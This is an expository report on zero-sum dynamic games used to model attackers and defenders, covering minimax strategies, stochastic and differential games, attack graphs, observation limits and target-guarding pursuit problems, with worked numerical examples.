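# Zero-sum dynamic games as models of attackers and defenders

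## What a zero-sum dynamic game is

A zero-sum dynamic game is a mathematical model of a contest in which two players act repeatedly and whatever one gains, the other loses. Security researchers use these games to model an attacker who tries, for example, to take over a computer network or raid a stretch of territory, and a defender who watches for signs of trouble and responds. They look for a rule of defence that holds up against any attacker, including one who has worked out the rule.

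In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs, the numbers that record how well each has done, always add up to zero, so one number describes the result for both. That number can be the defender's payoff, which is negative when the defender loses. The defender tries to make it as large as possible, and the attacker tries to make it as small as possible. The game is dynamic if the players move more than once and can react to what they have seen.

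### One guard and two targets

A defender has one guard and two targets. Target A is worth 3 and target B is worth 1. The attacker can strike one target, and the two sides choose at the same time. A guard at the right target stops the strike; a strike on the other target destroys it. The defender's payoffs are these:

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | −1 |
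| Defender guards B | −3 | 0 |

If the defender guards A, the more valuable target, an attacker who expects this will strike B, and the defender loses 1. Guarding B is worse, because the attacker then takes A. With a fixed choice, the defender can therefore guarantee no more than −1. A fixed choice also fails the attacker if the defender foresees it, because the defender then guards that target and the payoff is 0. Since −1 and 0 differ, one side would always do better by switching, whatever pair of fixed choices they make.

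The solution is to choose at random, with the right odds. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a set of odds over pure strategies a mixed strategy. Suppose the defender guards A with probability p. If the attacker strikes A, the expected payoff is −3(1 − p), since the defender loses 3 only when the guard is at B. If the attacker strikes B, it is −p. Raising p improves the first payoff and worsens the second. The defender can guarantee only the lower of the two, which is highest when they are equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4, and the expected payoff is −3/4 whichever target the attacker picks.

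The attacker can make the same calculation. If the attacker strikes A with probability q, the defender's expected payoff is −(1 − q) from guarding A and −3q from guarding B. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the expected payoff is again −3/4. The defender can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of at least −3/4, and the attacker can prevent it from being any higher, so −3/4 is called the value of the game.

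The attacker goes for the lesser target three times out of four, which may seem odd, but Williams (1954) got the same odds for the same example in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer on game theory written at the American research institute RAND. He counted what survives instead of what is lost, which adds 4 to every payoff, so his value is 3¼. Adding a constant to every payoff changes the value by that constant but does not change the best strategies.

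Williams also explained that the defender has to keep only the next draw secret. The attacker does no better by knowing the odds and every past choice. Commitment, which means announcing the odds before the attacker moves, therefore does not hurt the defender here. A chance device hides the next draw well because the defender does not know the result in advance either. Williams answered the complaint that it is irresponsible to leave a serious decision to a device by saying that all the careful reasoning has already gone into the payoffs and the odds.

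A defender who uses the wrong odds expects to lose more against an attacker who responds well. The expected loss is 1.5 if the guard's time is split evenly and the attacker strikes A, or 0.9 if the guard is at A nine times in ten and the attacker strikes B. The right odds have a drawback too, because a defender who uses them does not exploit a foolish opponent. Against an attacker who always strikes A, the defender still loses 3/4 on average with the 3/4 mixture, but would lose nothing by keeping the guard at A.

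The value −3/4 is an average, which no single play produces. If both sides use their best odds, the defender loses nothing in 6 plays out of 16, loses B in 9, and loses A in 1. Williams warned that reasoning from averages assumes the player can survive bad luck. If losing A would ruin the defender, 3 is the wrong number for that loss in the table, and a table that reflects what each side cares about will probably no longer be zero-sum.

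### The minimax theorem and its linear program

The defender's calculation and the attacker's ended at the same number. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write M for the payoff table, y for the defender's probabilities over the rows and x for the attacker's probabilities over the columns. The expected payoff is then yᵀMx, and the minimax theorem is the equation

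max over y of (min over x of yᵀMx) = min over x of (max over y of yᵀMx).

On the left, the defender picks odds first and the attacker replies knowing them; on the right, the attacker picks first. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the left side is at most the right side. The hard part of the theorem is proving that they are equal. A defender strategy that achieves the maximum on the left is called a maximin strategy.

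To find one, it helps to notice that the attacker's best reply need not be random. Any mixture of columns gives an average of the columns' payoffs, and an average is no lower than its lowest member. So the defender has to check only the pure strikes, and the search becomes a linear program: a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, for which fast standard methods exist. For the two targets the program is to choose y_A, y_B and v so as to maximise v, subject to

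- −3y_B ≥ v (the attacker strikes A)
- −y_A ≥ v (the attacker strikes B)
- y_A + y_B = 1, with neither probability negative.

The solution is y_A = 3/4, y_B = 1/4 and v = −3/4. The attacker has a matching program, which minimises a number w subject to −x_B ≤ w, −3x_A ≤ w and x_A + x_B = 1. Each program is the other's "dual", so their optimal values are equal by strong duality, a central theorem about linear programs. The minimax theorem follows directly, as von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*. Duality also helps check whether strategies are optimal. For any pair of strategies, the defender's guarantee is a lower bound on the value and the attacker's is an upper bound. If the bounds are equal, both strategies are optimal, however the players found them.

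When George Dantzig explained his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his minimax theorem for games. Dantzig's 1951 derivation of duality from the minimax theorem needs an extra assumption, which von Stengel shows is strong enough to prove duality by itself. Von Stengel gives a complete derivation without that assumption.

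### Adding time

Suppose the defender and the attacker meet every night. Each night is a stage, a round in which both players act and a payoff accrues. If the defender rebuilds every lost target by morning, the same game repeats each night, and the 3/4 mixture is still optimal.

Suppose instead that a destroyed target stays destroyed. The players now need to track the state, which is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Here the state is the set of targets still standing. Once either target is gone, the guard can stay with the other for good, so the attacker will get only one success, worth 3 or 1. If a failed strike carries no penalty, the attacker can keep trying until one succeeds, so guessing B correctly on one night only postpones the defender's loss. Staying at A limits the total damage to 1, while moving to B risks losing 3 for the sake of a delay. The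 defender should therefore guard A on more than three nights in four, and more still if the contest is likely to be long. The exact odds come from Shapley's operator, a calculation that summarizes future play as one number per state.

Chance can enter too. Perhaps a strike on an unguarded target succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. The model then needs transition probabilities, the odds of each possible next state given the current state and both actions. With these, the game is a stochastic game. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives the standard order of play:

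1. Both players learn the current state s.
2. The defender chooses an action a and the attacker an action b, simultaneously.
3. The defender receives the payoff r(s, a, b), and the attacker receives its negative.
4. Both players learn the actions, and chance draws the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b).

A strategy in such a game is a rule that gives the action, or the odds of each action, for everything the player may have observed. The number of such rules grows very quickly with the number of stages. Even in the version where the defender rebuilds every night, there are 4 possible records of play after one night and 16 after two. A pure strategy for three nights therefore specifies 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 choices between two actions, so each player has 2²¹, or about two million, pure strategies. For four nights the number is 2⁸⁵, roughly 4 × 10²⁵. A game with a fixed, finite number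 of stages is still a finite game, so the minimax theorem applies and the value exists, but the payoff table soon becomes too large to write down.

Two facts make the problem more manageable. First, a player who remembers the past loses nothing by randomising afresh at each stage instead of randomly choosing a pure strategy for the whole game at the outset. This is a theorem of Harold Kuhn, which Renault uses. Second, in many games a player can ignore most of the record and use a stationary strategy, which depends only on the current state, not on the date or on how the game got there. In the game with two targets, a stationary strategy is one set of odds for each of four states: both targets standing, only A, only B, or neither.

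### The discount factor

If a game has no fixed last stage, the sum of its payoffs may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the next stage's payoffs are multiplied. The defender then maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the payoff at the first stage, r₂ the payoff at the second, and so on. Economists often justify γ by interest rates or impatience. In security a different reading is more natural: Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that γ can stand for the probability that the game continues after the current move. The chance of reaching the third stage is then γ², which is exactly the weight on r₃, and the expected number of stages is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the game lasts ten stages on average. If the defender rebuilds every night, the value is ten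 times −3/4, or −7.5.

The game may end because the defender has caught the attacker or because the attacker has given up, as in one of the network games that Etesami and Başar (2019) survey in *Dynamic Games in Cyber-Physical Security*. A constant γ can represent such endings only if the chance of ending is the same whatever the players do. If better monitoring makes capture more likely, the modeller has to treat capture as a state that play never leaves, with transition probabilities that depend on the players' actions.

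The discount factor can be dropped, but this makes the theory harder. Littman notes that some games then have no optimal strategy, because it is always better to put off a risky action a little longer. Notation also varies between papers. Renault, for example, writes λ where this report writes 1 − γ, and multiplies the sum by λ so that the result is an average per stage.

### The same model with one player

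A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one player. The player sees the state, chooses an action and receives a payoff, and then chance draws the next state. A defender faces a Markov decision process when the attacker follows a known stationary strategy, because the attacker's behaviour is then another source of chance.

With one player, some optimal strategy always picks a definite action in each state, so the player never needs to randomise. In a game, a player that never randomises can do very badly against an opponent trained to beat it, as an experiment by Littman shows. He trained four players for a simplified version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Two learned by a standard method for one-player problems, which settles on a definite action in each state. The other two learned by a variant that solves a small linear program in each state and so can randomise. Against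 a simple hand-built opponent, the better deterministic player won 76.3 per cent of its games and the better randomising player won 53.7 per cent. Littman then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it. The deterministic players did not win a single game against their challengers. The randomising players won 35 and 37.5 per cent, short of the 50 per cent that an optimal strategy would secure, because a million steps of training had not been enough for them to learn one.

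The second test matters more for a defender, because a defence that worked against past attackers may still fail against one who has studied it.

### Who sees what

So far both players have seen the state and each other's past actions, but real defenders rarely have all this information. An intruder may control a machine for weeks before anyone notices, and an alarm may go off when nothing is wrong. The modeller therefore has to specify what each player observes at each stage and how reliable those observations are. A player's strategy can depend only on what that player has observed, so a defender who cannot see the state has to act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states.

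Game theorists distinguish imperfect information from incomplete information. Under imperfect information, the players know the rules and payoffs, but at least one of them does not see all the moves or states. For example, the defender may know how much damage an intrusion would do and how likely an alarm is to catch it, but not whether an intrusion has happened. Under incomplete information, at least one player does not know the rules or the payoffs. The defender may not know which targets the attacker wants, or whether a particular user is an attacker at all. Etesami and Başar describe a model with incomplete information, in which a node in a network may be regular or malicious and the defender revises the odds based on the node's behavior.

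A game can have either problem, both or neither. The distinction between them also depends partly on how the modeller sets up the game. If the defender can assign probabilities to the possible kinds of attacker, the modeller can make the attacker's kind part of the state, drawn at random at the start and shown only to the attacker. The defender's ignorance of the payoffs then becomes ignorance of the state. Definitions of perfect information also vary a little. Etesami and Başar call information perfect if the players know all past actions, while stricter definitions also rule out simultaneous moves.

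### Where the models came from

Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in his 1953 paper *Stochastic Games*. According to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015), this was the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley required play to end eventually with probability 1. Hoffman and Karp later studied games that never end in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966). Security researchers also took up the model. In *Game Strategies in Network Security* (2002), Lye and Wing treated an attacker and a network administrator as the two players of a stochastic game. *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (2010) models a network whose machines depend on one another, so that compromising one changes both the value and the vulnerability of the rest.

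## Turning a security problem into a game

Besides setting the payoffs, the modeler has to decide what the state includes, what each side can do in one stage, when play ends, who observes what, and whether time runs in stages or continuously. Most of these decisions give up some realism so that a computer can solve the game. It can be hard to notice when a model has given up too much, because the solution looks equally precise whether or not the model resembles the real system.

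### The state

An obvious way to define the state of a computer network is to list the machines that the attacker controls. With n machines there are 2ⁿ possible lists, so 20 machines give 1,048,576 states. If the modeller distinguishes between no access, ordinary user access and administrator access on each machine, 20 machines give 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. Each state needs its own payoffs and transition probabilities.

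The modeller can reduce the number of states by recording less. If the 20 machines are interchangeable, the model only needs to count the compromised ones, which leaves 21 states. But if one machine stores the passwords for all the others, five compromised machines could be a minor problem or a near-disaster, depending on whether that machine is among them. A stationary strategy based on the count has to treat both cases the same way.

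### Machines that depend on each other

Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar modeled a network of connected machines that differ in value in *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes*. The state is still a list of compromised machines, but losing one machine changes how much the others are worth and how easily they can be compromised. In a mobile phone network, for example, the failure of a controller puts every base station connected to it out of service, while the loss of one station leaves the rest working.

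In their worked example, three machines have basic worths of 10, 10 and 20. The model credits part of each machine's worth to the machines it depends on:

- Machine 1 keeps nine tenths of its worth, and one tenth goes to machine 3.
- Machine 2 keeps seven tenths, two tenths go to machine 1 and one tenth goes to machine 3.
- Machine 3 keeps everything.

The effective worths of machines 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 11, 7 and 22. Each is the loss if the attacker takes that machine first. If the attacker takes machine 1, machine 3's effective worth drops from 22 to 21 because it loses the part it received from machine 1. Machine 2's stays at 7 because the part of its worth that depended on machine 1 was already counted in machine 1's total.

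Vulnerability works in a similar way. Each machine has a level of support h between 0 and 1, which it gets partly from other machines. In the example, an attack on an undefended machine succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.3h, and an attack on a defended one with probability 0.5 − 0.3h. Machine 1 starts with h = 1, of which machine 2 provides 0.2. If the attacker compromises machine 2, the probability of a successful attack on an undefended machine 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.46. In a real network, this might happen because machine 2 holds data that help the attacker break into machine 1.

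When all three machines are intact, the best defence is to guard machine 3 about 93 per cent of the time and machine 1 the rest. The attacker attacks machine 1 with 61 per cent probability and machine 3 with 39 per cent. As in the game with one guard and two targets, the attacker usually strikes the less valuable target because the defender is usually guarding the more valuable one.

The defender's expected future loss is 19.6 if the network is intact but only 7.8 if the attacker already controls all of it, because Nguyen and colleagues count a loss once, at the moment of takeover. Once the whole network is compromised, the defender loses nothing more until it restores the network and the attacker can start again. This isn't a problem in their model, where restoration happens by chance. But if the defender could choose whether to restore the machines, the best choice would be to leave the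 attacker in control. A modeller who wants to include that choice should count a loss for every stage in which a machine stays compromised.

### Building a game from an attack graph

For a real system, writing out states by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss a route that an attacker could take. Khakpour and Parker, in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Attack-Defence Analysis in Software Systems*, start instead from an attack graph, a diagram of the steps by which an attacker could reach a goal and of what each step requires. They build the game as follows:

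1. A program called MulVAL generates the attack graph from a description of the system and the attacker's goal.
2. Each capability in the graph, such as being able to run code as an administrator on a certain server, becomes a yes-or-no variable. The state records which capabilities the attacker has.
3. Each attack step becomes a possible move. In one example, an attacker who can reach a server's remote login service, which has a known flaw, can crash the server with probability 0.74. If the attempt fails, nothing changes.
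4. The defender's responses take the same form. Patching another flaw works with probability 0.85, and also takes away the control that the attacker gained by using it.
5. A scheduling rule determines whose turn it is.

The probabilities come from experts and from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public system that rates how severe and how exploitable software flaws are. These ratings are not measured success rates, so a result such as "the defender blocks the attack with probability 0.68" is less exact than it looks. The graph also contains only the flaws that someone has entered into the description, so a defence that is optimal for the graph can fail against an attacker who knows of another flaw.

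Automation does not stop the state space from growing. A scenario with 50 nodes in the attack graph and 18 attack steps produced games with 17,600 to 97,000 states, depending on how often the defender could act. In tests based on a real network of 16 machines, Khakpour and Parker analysed games of up to about 1.4 million states in around two minutes each. Large graphs with many possible defences still caused state explosion.

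They made some games much smaller by merging attack steps that the defender cannot see with the visible steps that follow. For example, a hidden step that succeeds with probability 0.8 and a visible one that succeeds with probability 0.74 become a single step with probability 0.59. In one experiment, hiding four types of action cut the combined number of states and transitions from about 9.7 million to 0.6 million. They proved that merging leaves the defender's results unchanged, provided that the defender can see every capability that triggers a defence and the objective does not depend on how many steps play takes.

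### The moves

The two sides can choose simultaneously or in turn. Choices are simultaneous if neither side knows the other's current choice. For example, a guard schedule drawn up on Monday and an attack planned on Wednesday count as simultaneous if the attacker has not seen the schedule.

The order of moves can greatly change the value of a game. In the game with one guard and two targets, the value to the defender is −3/4 if both sides choose at once. It falls to −1 if the attacker sees where the guard is standing before striking, and rises to 0 if the guard can see the strike coming and move to meet it.

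Games with turns are easier to solve. If both sides see everything, neither needs to randomise, so a solution can specify a single action for each state. This makes it tempting to model a contest with turns even when the real one has none. A defence computed this way is predictable, and an attacker who acts without waiting for a turn may be able to exploit it.

A modeller who uses turns also has to decide how often each side gets one. Khakpour and Parker tested this by giving the defender a turn only after some of the attacker's 14 types of action, such as a suspicious log-in. The costs below are for a tax system and combine the damage from the attack with the cost of the defence.

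| Types of attacker action that give the defender a turn | Highest probability of blocking the attack | Lowest cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 732 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 277 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 205 |

The machines and their flaws were the same in every row. Going from two types to four more than doubled the probability of blocking the attack. Going from four to six hardly changed that probability, though the cost kept falling. An optimistic assumption about how quickly staff respond to alarms could therefore make a weak network look well defended.

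The size of the game also depends on how many actions each player can choose from in a stage. Nguyen and colleagues let each side pick one machine or do nothing. With 20 machines, each side has 21 actions, so each state has a payoff table with 441 entries. If each side could act on any set of machines at once, it would have more than a million actions, and each table would have more than a trillion entries. One machine per stage is reasonable for an intruder working by hand, but far too few for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine and can infect many at once. It is also far too few if a stage lasts a day and the attacker can take over a machine in ten minutes.

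### The end of the game

A fixed number of stages suits a contest with a known end, such as the protection of a three-day summit. The best strategy then usually depends on how many stages are left. In the version of the two-target game where a destroyed target stays destroyed, the defender should guard A with probability 3/4 on the last night, as in a single play, because there are no later nights to consider. On earlier nights the probability should be higher. If the contest continues past the last modelled night, the advice for the final nights is wrong.

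Discounting avoids an artificial last stage, but the discount factor has to fit the length of a stage. If a modeller switches from daily stages with a factor of 0.9 to hourly stages, the factor must rise to about 0.9958 to keep the game's average length at ten days. With 0.9 per hour, the game would last only ten hours on average, and an intruder who needs two weeks to reach the important data would look harmless.

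The modeller can also let play continue until one side reaches a goal. This suits questions such as whether the defender can keep an attacker away from a database with a probability of at least 90 per cent. But an attacker who can retry without limit or penalty will eventually succeed. An attack step that works 74 per cent of the time fails ten times in a row only about once in 700,000 tries. The model therefore has to include something that interrupts the attacker. In Khakpour and Parker's game, patches do this. In the three-machine example of Nguyen and colleagues, the defender has a 30 per cent chance of catching the attacker after each failed attack and ending the game. Other models let the defender decide when to stop, for example by disconnecting a system.

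### Who observes what

There are four basic possibilities for who sees the state:

| Who sees the state | Example | What the players have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A patrol boat and a smuggler follow each other on radar | Nothing hidden except the other side's next move |
| Only the attacker | An intruder knows which machines are compromised, while the defender sees only alarms, some of them false | The defender needs a belief about how far the intruder has got |
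| Only the defender | The defender watches an intruder move through a network that contains honeypots, which are decoy machines | The intruder needs a belief about which machines are real |
| Neither | The intruder does not know which machines are decoys, and the defender does not know where the intruder is | Each side needs a belief about the state and about what the other side believes |

Beliefs make a game much harder to solve. A belief about three machines assigns a probability to each of 8 states. These probabilities add up to 1, so 7 numbers describe the belief. A belief about 20 machines takes more than a million. There are also infinitely many possible beliefs, so the modeller can no longer list every situation and find the best odds for each.

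If the model assumes that both sides see everything, its solution may require actions that depend on facts the defender does not have, such as cleaning a machine as soon as the intruder takes it over. The calculated value will usually be too favourable as well. Khakpour and Parker consider full observation unrealistic for software systems because monitoring is expensive and some malicious activity is hard to tell from normal use.

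A modeller who does not know how much the attacker sees can assume that the attacker sees everything. As Khakpour and Parker note, a defence that wins against such an attacker also wins against one who sees less. But the assumption may lead the defender to spend more than necessary. It also makes decoys look useless, since they work only on an attacker who cannot tell that they are decoys.

### Stages or continuous time

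Stages suit most computer networks, where the defender can review alarms and choose a response at intervals. Modellers also use them for patrols and pursuits on a graph of connected places. In a chase across open ground or water, however, both sides can change direction at any moment. If a stage lasts ten seconds and a boat travels at 15 metres per second, the boat covers 150 metres between decisions, and the model may let it get past a guard who would have caught it in reality.

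A differential game has no stages. Its state changes continuously, and both players influence the rate of change. Rufus Isaacs founded the theory at RAND in the early 1950s, where Isaacs (1954), in *Differential Games II*, worked on its formal definition. Li, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games*, describe the usual zero-sum form. With s for the state, a for the defender's action and b for the attacker's, the state follows the equation

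ds/dt = f(s, a, b).

The defender receives a payoff at the rate r(s, a, b) until time T, plus a final payoff φ(s(T)) that depends on the final state. In a chase, for example, s contains both players' positions, a and b are their velocities, and φ might be the attacker's distance from the target when the chase ends.

Let V(t, s) be the value of the game that remains at time t if the state is s. Over a very short time Δ, the defender collects r(s, a, b)Δ and the state moves to s + f(s, a, b)Δ. The value now should therefore equal the payoff collected during Δ plus the value of the new position:

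V(t, s) ≈ max over a of (min over b of [r(s, a, b)Δ + V(t + Δ, s + f(s, a, b)Δ)]).

For small Δ, the last term is approximately V + Δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V · f), where ∇V lists how fast V changes as each coordinate of the state changes. Subtracting V from both sides, dividing by Δ and letting Δ shrink to zero gives Isaacs's equation:

∂V/∂t + max over a of (min over b of [r(s, a, b) + ∇V · f(s, a, b)]) = 0, with V(T, s) = φ(s).

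When both sides play as well as possible, the payoff the defender collects at each moment exactly offsets the change in the value of the rest of the game. This condition is often called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation.

In the formula, the defender chooses before the attacker. In many differential games the order makes no difference, because the maximum of the minimum equals the minimum of the maximum at every moment. This equality is Isaacs's condition, and when it holds, neither side needs to randomise. It holds if the two players' actions contribute separate terms to the expression in square brackets, because each player's best action then does not depend on the other's. In the game with one guard and two targets, the payoff instead depends on whether the guard and the attacker pick the same target, and no pair of fixed choices is stable.

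### Guarding a target

In one of Isaacs's problems, which resembles a security guard's job, an attacker runs towards a target and a defender tries to intercept the attacker as far from the target as possible. The payoff is the attacker's distance from the target at interception. Venkatesan and Sinha, in *The Target Guarding Problem Revisited*, describe Isaacs's solution for players who run at the same speed, can turn instantly, and always see each other's positions.

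Suppose the defender starts at (0, 0), the attacker at (4, 0), and the target is at (1, 3). The perpendicular bisector of the line between the players is the vertical line x = 2. The defender can reach every point left of this line before the attacker can, and the attacker can reach every point right of it first. The target is on the defender's side, so the attacker cannot get there first. The attacker's best option is to run to the point on the bisector closest to the target, (2, 3). The defender runs there too. Both cover √13, or about 3.6, and arrive together, so the defender stops the attacker at distance 1 from the target.

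Isaacs's equation confirms this. If the attacker is at distance d_A from the target, the defender is at distance d_D from it, and the players are L apart, the distance from the target to the bisector is

V = (d_A² − d_D²) / 2L = (18 − 10) / 8 = 1.

There is no payoff before interception and V does not depend on time, so the equation requires only that the two players' effects on V cancel out. The defender raises V fastest by running towards (2, 3), and the attacker lowers it fastest by running towards the same point. Their effects cancel because each changes V by about 0.90 per unit of distance.

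The defender should keep aiming at the point on the current bisector that is closest to the target. If the attacker strays from its best path, the bisector shifts, the defender's path curves, and the interception happens farther from the target. If the defender instead runs to the target and waits there, the attacker can come right up to it. Running towards the attacker's current position is even worse. If the attacker heads straight for the target, the defender ends up chasing from behind at the same speed, never gets closer than about 0.59 to the attacker, and loses the target.

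Lee and Bakolas (2021), in *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space*, solve the problem for an attacker slower than the defender and any convex target, meaning one without dents or holes. The places that the attacker can reach before the defender form a disc around the attacker, and the defender can protect the target if the disc and the target do not overlap. If the attacker in the example runs at half the defender's speed, the disc has its centre at about (5.3, 0) and a radius of about 2.7, and the defender can keep the attacker about 2.6 from the target.

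Venkatesan and Sinha show that an attacker who is faster than the defender can reach a point target anywhere on an open plane by going around the defender. The defender's only option is to get to the target and wait. They also show that if the defender only has to come within a certain distance of the attacker, the possible interception points no longer lie on a line or a circle. The equation for the defender's position at interception then has degree 12, or degree 8 if the speeds are equal. The line or circle still gives a good approximation if the capture distance is small compared with the distance the defender runs.

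Instant turning is another strong assumption. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) discusses Isaacs's "homicidal chauffeur" game, in which the driver of a fast car that turns slowly tries to run over a slow but nimble pedestrian. Whether the pedestrian can escape forever depends on more than the two speeds, and the state has to include the car's direction as well as both positions. A model that treats a ship or an aircraft as a point that can turn on the spot may predict interceptions that the real vehicle cannot make.

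In differential games, both players usually see the whole state. According to Weintraub and colleagues, Isaacs thought games with restricted information appeared to be "the most vital area for future research". Researchers have since studied several such games, including some in which both players have noisy measurements.

### Several attackers and defenders

The state space also grows quickly with the number of players in continuous-time games. One attacker and one defender moving on a plane have four coordinates in total, so solving Isaacs's equation on a grid with 100 points per coordinate involves 100 million grid points. Two attackers and two defenders have eight coordinates, which raises the number to 10¹⁶.

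*Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by splitting a large contest into many small ones. The defenders outnumber the attackers and wait in a ring around a fixed target. Rays from the target divide the ring into sectors, one for each defender. As attackers come into range, the defenders share the attackers' directions with their neighbours and shift the boundaries to even out the workload. Under certain conditions, each defender faces at most one attacker. Each pair then plays its own zero-sum differential game, which ends when the defender catches the attacker or when the attacker reaches the protected inner circle or crosses into another sector.

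In the simulations, slower defenders intercepted faster attackers. This is consistent with the result for a single defender, because here an attacker who sidesteps one defender runs into a neighbour's sector. The defenders also start in good positions and only need to come within a set distance of an attacker. Each defender's computing time stayed nearly constant as the number of players grew. However, the guarantee of at most one attacker per defender holds only if the attackers approach from sufficiently different directions, and attackers who know this could arrive in a tight group.

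## Opposed payoffs and what counts as a solution

So far, a solution has meant a defender strategy whose worst case is as good as possible. Game theory has other solution concepts, and in many games they lead to different strategies. In a zero-sum game with a value, they all give the defender the same payoff, which is much of the appeal of modelling the attacker's payoffs as the exact opposite of the defender's. Real attackers seldom have exactly opposite payoffs, so a modeller needs to know which results still hold without that assumption.

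### Three solutions that agree

Let u(y, x) be the defender's expected payoff if the defender uses strategy y and the attacker uses strategy x. These can be odds for a single stage or rules for a whole dynamic game. The defender could choose y in three ways:

- Maximin play: pick the y with the highest worst-case payoff.
- Nash equilibrium: play one half of a pair (y, x) in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.
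- Stackelberg commitment: announce the y that does best once the attacker has heard it and chosen a best response.

Suppose the game has a value v and both players have strategies that achieve it. The defender's maximin strategy y* then gives u(y*, x) ≥ v for every x, and the attacker's minimax strategy x* gives u(y, x*) ≤ v for every y. Together, these inequalities imply u(y*, x*) = v. The defender cannot get more than v against x*, and the attacker cannot push the payoff below v against y*, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

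Conversely, take any Nash equilibrium (y, x) and call its payoff w. The attacker cannot lower the payoff by switching, so y guarantees w. No strategy guarantees more than v, so w ≤ v. The defender cannot raise the payoff by switching, so x holds the defender to w, which means w ≥ v. Therefore w = v, and y is a maximin strategy.

In the easiest case, the defender commits to a strategy y and announces it. The attacker then replies with the x that minimises the defender's payoff u(y, x), so the best announcement is by definition a maximin strategy, which gives the defender v, the value of the game.

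The proof also shows that whether a strategy can be part of an equilibrium does not depend on the opponent's strategy. So if a game has several equilibria, the defender's strategy from one and the attacker's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. The defender therefore does not have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. Equilibria may not be interchangeable when the players' payoffs are not opposed. For example, if two patrols want to meet at one of two gates, meeting at either gate is an equilibrium, but the patrols miss each other if each follows a different one.

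Without opposed payoffs, commitment can be worth much more than equilibrium play. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this example, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out and chooses Left, so both get 1. If the row player can instead commit to playing Down slightly more than half the time, the column player prefers Right, and the row player gets almost 2.5.

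The solutions also differ in how hard they are to compute. Solving one linear program gives maximin strategies for a payoff table. For commitment with general payoffs, Conitzer describes a method that solves one linear program for each of the follower's actions and keeps the best result. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game with general payoffs. This problem is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no such method exists.

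### What the guarantee requires

The inequality u(y*, x) ≥ v holds for every x, so the maximin guarantee holds even if the attacker is irrational, changes plans partway through, or has goals the defender doesn't know. It does depend on the defender's own payoffs and on the rules of the game, including the list of things the attacker can do. By contrast, most of the 127 journal articles covered in *A review of attacker-defender games* (2024) assume perfect rationality, risk neutrality and complete information.

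An advanced persistent threat is a long, stealthy intrusion, usually aimed at a particular organisation, and the defender may not know what the attacker is after. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) therefore substitutes the defender's losses for the attacker's unknown payoffs. This makes the game zero-sum, and its solution limits the defender's loss whatever the attacker's aims are.

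The defender's own losses can be uncertain too. One expert may rate a patch highly effective because it closes the hole the intruder needs, while another rates it useless because the intruder has already installed a back door. The paper keeps the whole distribution of losses for each combination of defence and attack instead of averaging such opinions. It ranks defences by how likely the worst category of damage is, and uses the next category only to break ties. This suits a defender who could not survive the worst case, but it is extreme, because a defence with a 0.9 per cent chance of the worst damage ranks above one with a 1 per cent chance even if it makes moderate damage far more common.

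The guarantee can fail badly if the defender's payoffs are wrong. *Where to Hide the Traps* (Mohamed and Al-Kuwari, 2026) studies a client who sends a quantum computation to an untrusted server. The client hides traps among the working positions, and tampering with a trap can expose the server. The client must choose where to put the traps without knowing how damage from several positions combines.

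For example, suppose that tampering always ruins the result at two critical positions and ruins it with probability 0.3 at four others. The client has one trap, which always detects tampering. If tampering with several positions does only as much damage as the worst of them, the client should put the trap at each of the two critical positions half the time. The server then succeeds with probability at most 1/2. But if the damage adds up, the server can ruin the result undetected by tampering with all four lesser positions, where the client never puts the trap.

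Mohamed and Al-Kuwari recommend placing traps in proportion to the damage at each position. The damages in the example total 3.2, so each critical position gets the trap with probability 1/3.2. The server's chance of success is then at most 1 − 1/3.2, or about 0.69, under either rule. The client gives up some protection in the optimistic case for a guarantee that holds in both cases.

### When the attacker wants something else

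A maximin strategy limits the defender's expected loss whatever the attacker wants, but another strategy can do much better if the defender knows the attacker's aim. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game cares only about B, the target worth 1. The maximin defender guards A three-quarters of the time, so the attacker strikes B and the defender loses 3/4 on average. A defender who knew the attacker's aim could guard B 99 per cent of the time and lose only 0.01 on average. Guarding B all the time would be riskier, because an attacker with no chance of success at B would have no reason to prefer it and might strike A.

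This defender needs to be fairly sure. If the attacker in fact wants to do as much damage as possible, a guard who is at B 99 per cent of the time loses 2.97 on average. If the probability that the attacker cares only about B is π, the expected loss is

0.01π + 2.97(1 − π),

which is less than 3/4 only if π is above 3/4. Below that level of confidence, the maximin mixture is the better choice.

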